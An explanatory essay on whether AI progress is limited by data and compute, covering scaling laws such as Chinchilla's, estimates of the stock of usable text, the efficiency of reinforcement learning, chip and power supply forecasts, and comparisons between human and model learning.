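# Whether AI Progress Is Limited by Its Need for Data and Compute, and Whether Automation Will Reduce That Need

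## How machine learning depends on data and compute

In machine learning, programmers write a procedure for learning, and the program gains its abilities by applying that procedure to examples. The most prominent products of machine learning are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from trillions of words, on computing clusters that few organisations can afford. Some researchers expect this need for data and computation to limit AI progress. Others take it as a sign that current methods are wasteful and need replacing. Still others expect efficiency gains to reduce the need, and AI systems increasingly help to find those gains.

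### From text to a trained model

Before training begins, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary contains tens of thousands of distinct tokens. The model is a large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function. Models range from millions to over a trillion parameters, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026).

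Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this through the rest of the corpus. Developers can use text on the scale of the web because the text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it. SmolLM3, a small open model that van Duijn and colleagues describe, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code.

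Loss measures how badly a model predicts. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens would give about 10.4. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss (4 and 32,000 in these two cases), so log-perplexity is the same as loss. Pretraining loss is the loss on data that the model has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured it for 13 of its models on a fixed, held-out set of its own code. Using a fixed set matters because some text is easier to predict and different tokenizers split text differently.

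OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict the next token in a very large corpus.

The most important of those techniques is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic checker. The model writes several answers to a problem, the checker marks each as right or wrong, and the training software makes answers like the right ones more likely. Developers therefore need problems and a way to mark the answers more than they need further text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest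 assistant among the things models learn at this stage.

Pretraining loss does not reflect capabilities gained through later training, such as reinforcement learning (RL). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from RL. So a limit on how far pretraining can go would not automatically limit what AI systems can do.

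Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. In pretraining, each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Anthropic has put most of the Claude models it released in 2026 at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's figure. The forum writer backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes reinforcement learning.

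### What more data and compute buy

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and training compute. The best known comes from the team that built Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

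L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences could continue in more than one way. The term with N is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the term with D is the penalty for learning from a limited amount of text. Only these two penalties can shrink, and together they are the reducible part of the loss.

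Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. According to a 2020 scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and they tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, was trained on more than four times as much text, and beat Gopher on a large range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, which was more than seven points higher than Gopher's score.

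Putting both models into the formula, and then multiplying Chinchilla's parameters and tokens by ten and by a hundred, gives these values:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss | Reducible part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 0.30 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |
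| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute and only halves the reducible part of the loss. Further scaling keeps reducing the loss, but each halving requires another tenfold increase in data and hundredfold increase in compute, which is the basic reason people worry about both.

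The formula also shows why a shortage of one input hurts. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and a model of unlimited size, the size penalty vanishes but the data penalty of 0.16 stays, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.85. That is worse than the 1.81 in the table, whatever the developer spends on chips. (D here stands for fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that saw their data about once, and it does not describe what happens when a model reads the same corpus many times.)

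Within that bound, a developer can trade one input for the other. By the same formula, a model with 280 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss if trained on about 0.75 trillion tokens, using roughly half as much text as Chinchilla and about twice as much compute.

The constants in the Chinchilla formula are not exact. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, fitted the formula again and got L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. The original fit was wrong because the fitting software stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants added to the error. It implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team used 20 for Chinchilla. The new fit implies about 20. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*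 (2025), also supports the advice on balancing size and data. With the revised constants, the loss in the worked example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, and its reducible part falls by slightly more than half. The curve keeps the same shape, which is all the older constants are now useful for showing. Neither set of constants should be expected to give the loss of a 2026 model, which learns from different data by better methods.

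The other caution is that loss measures prediction rather than skill. In the formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.06, yet Chinchilla did clearly better on MMLU. Lowering the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 only halves the reducible loss, but we can't tell from this how much more the better model could do.

### Getting more from the same inputs

Everything so far holds the method of training fixed, but methods improve, and four terms describe by how much.

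Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A method that reaches a certain test score after 100 billion tokens is ten times as sample-efficient as one that needs a trillion. As with the trade-off between model size and training text, saving data can require more compute, so better sample efficiency doesn't necessarily make training cheaper.

Software progress is any improvement in algorithms or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, prefers this term to the more common "algorithmic progress" because much of the improvement may come from better data. If a capability took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²³ today, software progress has reduced the training compute it requires by three quarters.

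The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed for a given capability. If an improvement cuts the compute needed to a quarter, the gain is 4. Most published estimates of the gain are several-fold per year, with wide error bars.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain since some reference date. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP after a fourfold gain has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and should get a model as capable as the old methods would have produced with four times the compute.

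With methods 100 times as efficient as Chinchilla's, a developer could reach the table's loss of 1.81 using Chinchilla's compute budget. By this accounting, a hundredfold better method has the same effect as a hundredfold larger cluster. This is a simplification because it assumes the gain is the same for training runs of every size. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that gains differ greatly between small and large runs. If an improvement helps mainly in large runs, a developer without the compute for them gets little from it.

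### The argument in steps

With these terms, the reasoning that leads from today's expensive training to much more capable systems goes as follows.

1. Learning, by present methods, needs a great deal of data and compute. On the Chinchilla curve each halving of the reducible loss takes about ten times the data and a hundred times the compute.
2. Both inputs are scarce. The stock of human-written text is finite, and chips, electricity and money all constrain training compute.
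3. Efficiency gains lower the need. A developer with fixed inputs can still make better models if software progress continues.
4. Automation may produce such gains faster. Finding better training methods is research, and AI systems now do part of it; Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as having begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Better systems could then find further gains sooner.
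5. So capabilities may grow further than the supply of text and chips suggests. They may also do so without people understanding the methods, since a developer can adopt a technique because it scores well in tests, before anyone can explain why it works.

Steps 1 and 2 rest mostly on measurement, while steps 3 and 4 are forecasts, and the move from step 3 to step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Adding researchers, human or artificial, does not automatically produce more results, because testing their ideas takes compute. Ho raises a related problem. If much of past software progress came from a few innovations whose benefits appear at large scale, then faster research with the same chips may yield less than the historical record suggests. Ho treats the compute bottleneck as a reason for doubt but does not call it decisive, partly because better data might bring large gains without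 more compute.

People hold three main views about these steps. Some think data and compute set a lasting limit because learning takes a lot of both, both are scarce, and efficiency gains cannot make up for the scarcity for long, whether people or machines do the research. Others focus on step 1 and think present learning methods need replacing. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model reads, and they take this as evidence of a problem in how the models learn, which neither larger clusters nor small refinements will fix. A third group accepts all the steps and expects automated research to reduce the need for data and compute, though its members disagree widely about how fast the later steps would follow.

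The second and third of these views are compatible. Someone can think that present methods are badly wasteful and also expect AI systems to find the replacement. In that case, the more wasteful present methods are, the more room there is for software progress.

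## The view that data and compute set a lasting limit

Those who expect a lasting limit argue that developers got this far largely by buying more chips and collecting more text. The text will run out because people write only so much. Chips will not run out in the same way, but each improvement takes many times as much computing as the one before, so eventually nobody will be able to pay for the next one.

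Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, came close to this view in November 2026 (summarised in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks there is too little new, high-quality data to sustain it and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects progress to continue, with the next phase relying on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

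### How much usable text exists

The usual estimate of the text supply comes from the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Together, these figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

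They then adjusted the estimate for quality and repetition. Much web text is too poor to be useful, and filtering experiments suggested that developers can keep only 10% to 40% of it without losing much. But a model can train on the same text several times, which the team took to be worth three to five times as much fresh text. With middle values for both adjustments, 510 trillion tokens shrink to about 100 trillion and then grow to about 400 trillion, which is also the team's projection for the year in which models reach the limit. People more often quote 300 trillion for the adjusted stock, as Silicon Canals does, but most of either total comes from counting the same text more than once.

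The team combined two projections of demand. One extended the historical growth in training sets, which was about 2.4-fold a year and had brought the largest to roughly 10 trillion tokens. The other calculated dataset size from compute. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, as with Chinchilla, then C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, so D = √(20C/6). On the median projection, demand meets supply in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the web version of the study, gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would reach that point about a year earlier.

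According to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*, the team predicted in its first paper that high-quality text would run out by 2026, then pushed the date back after researchers learned to make better use of the data they had. The later interval still stands, and we can check whether it is on track by putting current training runs into the formula, with a correction for sparse models. These models, which are now common, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They reach a given loss with less compute but need more text. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), suggests that the best ratio for a very sparse model may be about 240 tokens per active parameter.

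| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 240 per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 18 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of | 41 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | What OpenAI's Abilene site could train in 2026 | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
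| 5 × 10²⁸ | The median forecast for 2028 | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

(These figures treat all the compute as pretraining, so they overstate the text needed for a model that had a lot of RL.)

At 20 tokens per parameter, today's known models need far less data than the stock holds. Very sparse models need much more, and training one on a 2026 cluster could already use the whole stock. Nesov puts the training sets of two open models from 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, at 36 and 40 trillion tokens. If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year from there, they would reach 400 trillion tokens around the end of 2027, close to the forecast's median. But a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year would need about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to reach 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a twentieth of that 2026 figure, so 2028 now looks early for a developer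 like Anthropic.

The supply is also less accessible than the estimate implies. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025) reports that more and more websites block the programs that collect training text, while usable web content grows by less than 10% a year. Some languages have much less text than others. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, describes a government plan to build national datasets by 2028. Developers are also buying printed books, and TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are snapping up old books in bulk", 2026) reports single orders of up to a million used copies.

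Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data and more efficient learning would probably let developers keep making progress after they ran out of text.

### Why each gain costs a multiple of the last

Scaling laws are power laws, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor shrinks the reducible loss by a fixed factor. On the Chinchilla curve, each halving of that loss takes a hundred times as much compute as the last, and so costs a hundred times as much. If the first halving cost $100 million, the second would cost $10 billion and the third $1 trillion.

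A commenter on Nesov's post gives what they call the standard explanation for why the returns shrink but never vanish. The world contains a huge number of things that are individually rare. After trillions of tokens, a model has mastered the common things. The things it still gets wrong may appear once in a hundred billion tokens, and once it learns those, the remaining ones may appear once in a trillion. The developer therefore has to collect far more text to show it enough examples.

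Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) drew a pessimistic conclusion from requirements of this kind in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They argued that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, needs a lot of data and compute by design, because it starts with a very flexible model and uses data to learn which factors matter. In their simulation, only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. To reach the same accuracy, a model restricted in advance to those 10 needed 15 observations, while a fully flexible model needed 1,500. Regularization, which discourages a model from relying on factors it doesn't need, cut that to 175 but reduced the compute needed by much less.

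Thompson and colleagues calculated a theoretical minimum for how much compute must grow to reduce error. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. If the model must grow in step with the data, compute rises by 4 × 4 = 16 times, the fourth power of the improvement. In practice, compute on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, had risen with about the ninth power, so halving the error took around 500 times as much. A second measure, based on the hardware that developers reported using, gave roughly the fourteenth power. At that rate, cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute, which they estimated would cost about $100 billion. They called progress along these lines "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

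Since then, developers have paid far more than seemed plausible in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and companies now invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centers. Methods also improved within deep learning. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7.

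Thompson and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that further progress would need much more efficient methods, whether inside deep learning or outside it. Their calculation still fairly describes what happens if methods stay fixed, but their expectation that the limits would soon constrain progress now looks wrong.

### The claim that pretraining had stalled

By late 2024, many people thought AI progress had reached the limit. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the models released over the next year and a half showed little sign of much larger pretraining runs. In November 2024, press reports said that people at the leading labs were disappointed with their next models.

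That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that compute was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. He concluded that pretraining as people knew it would end. He named AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors, and he still expected AI to become far more capable.

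GPT-4.5 added to the impression in 2025 that progress was stalling. It used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and OpenAI soon retired it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, took this as a sign that the era of scaling up pretraining was over. He inferred that progress would now depend on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and that many familiar trends in AI might not continue.

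Much of the pause occurred because the chips weren't available yet. By Nesov's figures, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 24,000 chips in 2022. The next generation used about 3 × 10²⁶ on 100,000 better chips, in clusters that only came into use in 2024. Even that fifteenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by only about a third on the Chinchilla curve. RL was new and offered larger gains for the money, so labs had good reason to spend on it first.

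Progress does not appear to have stalled since then. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes capabilities as advancing quickly, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster in 2026 than in earlier years. Sutskever's premise is better supported than the claim of a stall, since the supply of human text still grows much more slowly than compute.

### How much a model learns from reinforcement learning

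RL is an obvious place to put compute when text runs short. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a deliberate cap on pretraining would also push labs to get more out of RL. Ord thinks RL is a very inefficient substitute for pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares how much information pretraining and RL give the model for the same amount of computation.

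In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits of information, so that is the most the model can learn from each token. A partly trained model already predicts tokens well, so for most of pretraining the most it can learn is closer to 3 bits per token.

In RL on checkable tasks, the model generates a whole attempt and then receives only a pass-or-fail result. That result carries at most one bit of information, when the chance of passing is 50%, and an average of about 0.08 bits when the chance is 99%. DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model, generated about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. Overall, Ord estimates that RL provides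 between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, a hundredfold increase in inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering) raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning (RL) raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. A forum version, *How well does RL scale?*, adds that a gain like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would take about a million times the RL compute. Ord argues that RL produced such large gains in 2024 and 2025 because labs started with almost no RL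 compute and could afford to multiply it many times.

The count of bits is correct, but it is a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that RL was still a small part of the training cost of o1 and o3. Ord's numbers therefore imply that RL gave o3 less than a thousandth of the information that pretraining did. Yet RL produced much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. Ord acknowledges that knowing whether a solution works is nearly always useful, while much of what a model learns from the web is the exact wording of hasty comments. Ord also notes that RL can provide more than one bit per attempt when developers can give partial credit.

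The argument from test scores is harder to dismiss this way, because it predicts large early gains from a low base. But the evidence for it is weak, since OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis and the slopes rest on a handful of points. Epoch AI also cites smaller-scale experiments in which a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope, so a curve from 2024 may be a poor guide to RL in 2026. Inference costs also become less of a burden over time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

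How broadly RL improves models is uncertain. Ord hypothesizes that it makes them very good at what labs train them on and adds little elsewhere, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 turned out to have abilities that nobody had planned. Nesov raised a related doubt in 2025, citing experiments in which researchers gave models many attempts at each problem. Models did better after RL when they had few attempts, but the original model solved more problems when it had enough of them (between 8 and 400, depending on the benchmark), as if RL had only made existing abilities more reliable. Epoch AI disputes that this is true in general, pointing to long tasks that models could not do before RL with any amount of inference compute.

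I put the most weight on Ord's argument about long tasks. As tasks grow from minutes to weeks, each attempt gets longer, but a pass or fail result still gives only one bit of information. RL should therefore need more compute unless developers find good ways to score the steps in between.

### Chips, power and money in 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million H100 equivalents, a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. Demand has exceeded supply: rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data center and part of another.

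The power capacity of AI data centers has grown along with the chips. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and the company forecasts more than 10 in 2027. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 were operating in April 2026.

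Nesov estimates that building a system for the largest training runs cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and that the Abilene site costs $22 billion to $28 billion. A training run uses such a system for only a few months, so training one model costs much less, but someone has to finance the whole system first.

Whether investors will keep doing so is uncertain. The Stanford panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. The large cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on AI. But the companies that sell AI are doing very well. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Both can be true because customers can pay for AI long before it improves their own results, though they may eventually stop paying if it never does.

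Local opposition is a newer obstacle. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. One such vote may only move a data center to another town, but relocating gets harder if most towns vote the same way.

### The forecast of a slowdown around 2028 to 2030

Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been rising about 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for about 1.4-fold of that, and bigger budgets account for the rest. Continuing at this pace would take a system costing about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and one costing $770 billion in 2030, which he does not expect without a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power would rise only about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and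 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the supply of chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their amount each year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world's spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

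Construction times could slow growth in compute even where money is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a lab spending up to $1 billion on chips waits about half a year for them. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a project of $10 billion to $30 billion, which may need its own power plant, takes two to three.

Commenters on Nesov's post questioned how sharp the slowdown would be. One argued that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink when demand stopped rising, which would make computing cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. The same commenter expected chip factories to keep expanding and estimated later growth at about 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. Another commenter thought that a slowdown in compute by 2029 would not clearly slow AI progress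 until 2031 or 2032, because labs take time to learn how to use the chips they have. Epoch AI doesn't expect an abrupt stop either, since even a flat budget adds new and better chips every year.

Revenue growth could postpone these limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the labs' revenues will reach that scale before then if they keep tripling each year. Anthropic's annual rate was reportedly close to $45 billion by May 2026. If it tripled each year from there, it would reach about $400 billion in 2028, enough to make a $140 billion system look affordable, and $1.2 trillion in 2029, or about 1% of world output for a single company. AI companies would need revenues on roughly that scale to finance the $770 billion system of 2030, and could earn them only if AI had taken over a noticeable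 share of the world's paid work.

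## The view that present learning methods need replacing

Shortages of text and chips limit the way AI systems learn now, and people evidently learn in a different way. Those who think children's learning shows that the present method is at fault expect a better one to need far less data, and some expect it to need far less compute too.

### People and models in numbers

A small child hears a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, the total reaches tens of millions by age 12, and researchers usually round up to 100 million by 13, or about 130 million tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the training sets of leading open models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 to 300,000 times as much. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear and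 read 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, which leaves a similar gap.

The gap in compute is much smaller. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, estimated the brain's compute mainly from the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

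Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100 times as many. Across Carlsmith's range, the run uses between 1 and 10,000 times as many operations as the brain. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a forum post, gives a narrower range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations for the brain over the same period. It adds that a brain moves far more data in and out of memory than GPT-4's training did, so counting arithmetic alone may make the brain look more efficient than it is.

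At Patel's rate, the 30-year-old has also taken in about 350 million words. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens has read nearly 100,000 times as much, using 100 times the compute. The brain therefore does nearly a thousand times as much computation per word as the model, although much of that computation has nothing to do with words. People use far less data than models but only moderately less compute, which suggests that a replacement method could reduce the need for data more than the need for compute.

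### Whether evolution did the training

Sutskever, who declared "peak data" in 2024, now runs Safe Superintelligence, which is looking for a better method. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people and that this is the fundamental problem. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first student, only more so, because labs collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

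Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research, because he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He did not publicly describe his own method, but he did discuss value functions as one ingredient. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, much as a learner driver can sense they are driving badly long before an examiner tells them. Sutskever thinks value functions would make RL more efficient, but they cannot be the whole answer because RL could reach the same results without them, more slowly.

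The usual reply to comparisons with people is that evolution has already trained them. An experiment by Dubey and colleagues in 2018, which *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes, shows how much prior knowledge helps. The researchers altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize objects such as ladders and monsters by sight. When they masked the main visual cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish the game instead of under 2. A learning program that had never relied on the meaning of those objects hardly suffered when they lost it. (The experiment cannot separate what people inherit from what they learn in childhood.)

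Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained model. Its roughly three billion base pairs hold about 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, which would take up 5 terabytes at one byte each, nearly 7,000 times as much as the genome holds. He thinks evolution found something more like the settings of the learning process and the goals that steer it, and that the brain still does its equivalent of training during life.

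Sutskever grants in reply that evolution may have prepared people to see, hear and move, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. But he points out that people also learn to program from relatively few examples, though their distant ancestors never wrote software. He infers that people simply have a better way of learning than current AI systems do.

These rejoinders rule out the idea that a baby starts life with the equivalent of a pretrained model, but they do not show how hard the better method would be to find. Even a design that fits in a few hundred megabytes can take an enormous search to discover, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a vast number of lifetimes to search. Programming may also draw on older abilities, such as language and planning, so its recent origin is weaker evidence than Sutskever suggests.

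### Whether the senses make up the difference

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, also wants new methods, but he starts from the opposite premise, that children learn from more data than language models do, mostly through their eyes. In slides from a 2024 talk at Harvard, he multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years. The result is about 1.15 petabytes, 57 times the 20 terabytes of text he assumed for a language model. In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed systems that learn to predict how the world will change and use those predictions to plan.

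*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* revises LeCun's estimate. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, rather than the 10 bytes he assumed, and the two eyes see much the same scene. Training sets have also grown since 2024. With these changes, a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes through the eyes, roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. If a bit from the eye were worth as much as a bit of text, people would have no advantage in data efficiency.

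The abilities of blind people are the main difficulty for this explanation. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, gave a rough estimate in a comment on the essay that vision accounts for over 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and that this is still enough. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that visual data is extremely repetitive, since people spend much of their lives looking at the same few rooms. Training on images as well as text has also not changed the slope of the scaling laws much.

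So the quantity of sensory data can't explain why people learn well from few words, but its content might help explain it. A child who has handled cups and watched them fall needs to learn only the word "cup", whereas a text-only model has to infer what cups are like from sentences about them. Blind children can learn what cups are like through touch and movement.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

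People who think the gap is mostly an illusion also argue that a trained model can learn quickly. A model that has never seen a programming interface can often use it correctly after reading the documentation once. Gwern mentions an experiment in which a language model learned to translate an unknown language from a book. On this view, it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with the training of a network that starts from random numbers, because the teenager already has some 17 years of experience.

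Networks also beat people on some measures of learning. GPT-3 could memorize whole pages of text after training on them once, and even a poor language model of 2024 had knowledge of more subjects than any human being. So some of those trillions of tokens go toward a breadth of knowledge that no child acquires. Sutskever accepts that a 15-year-old has much less knowledge than a model, but thinks the 15-year-old understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

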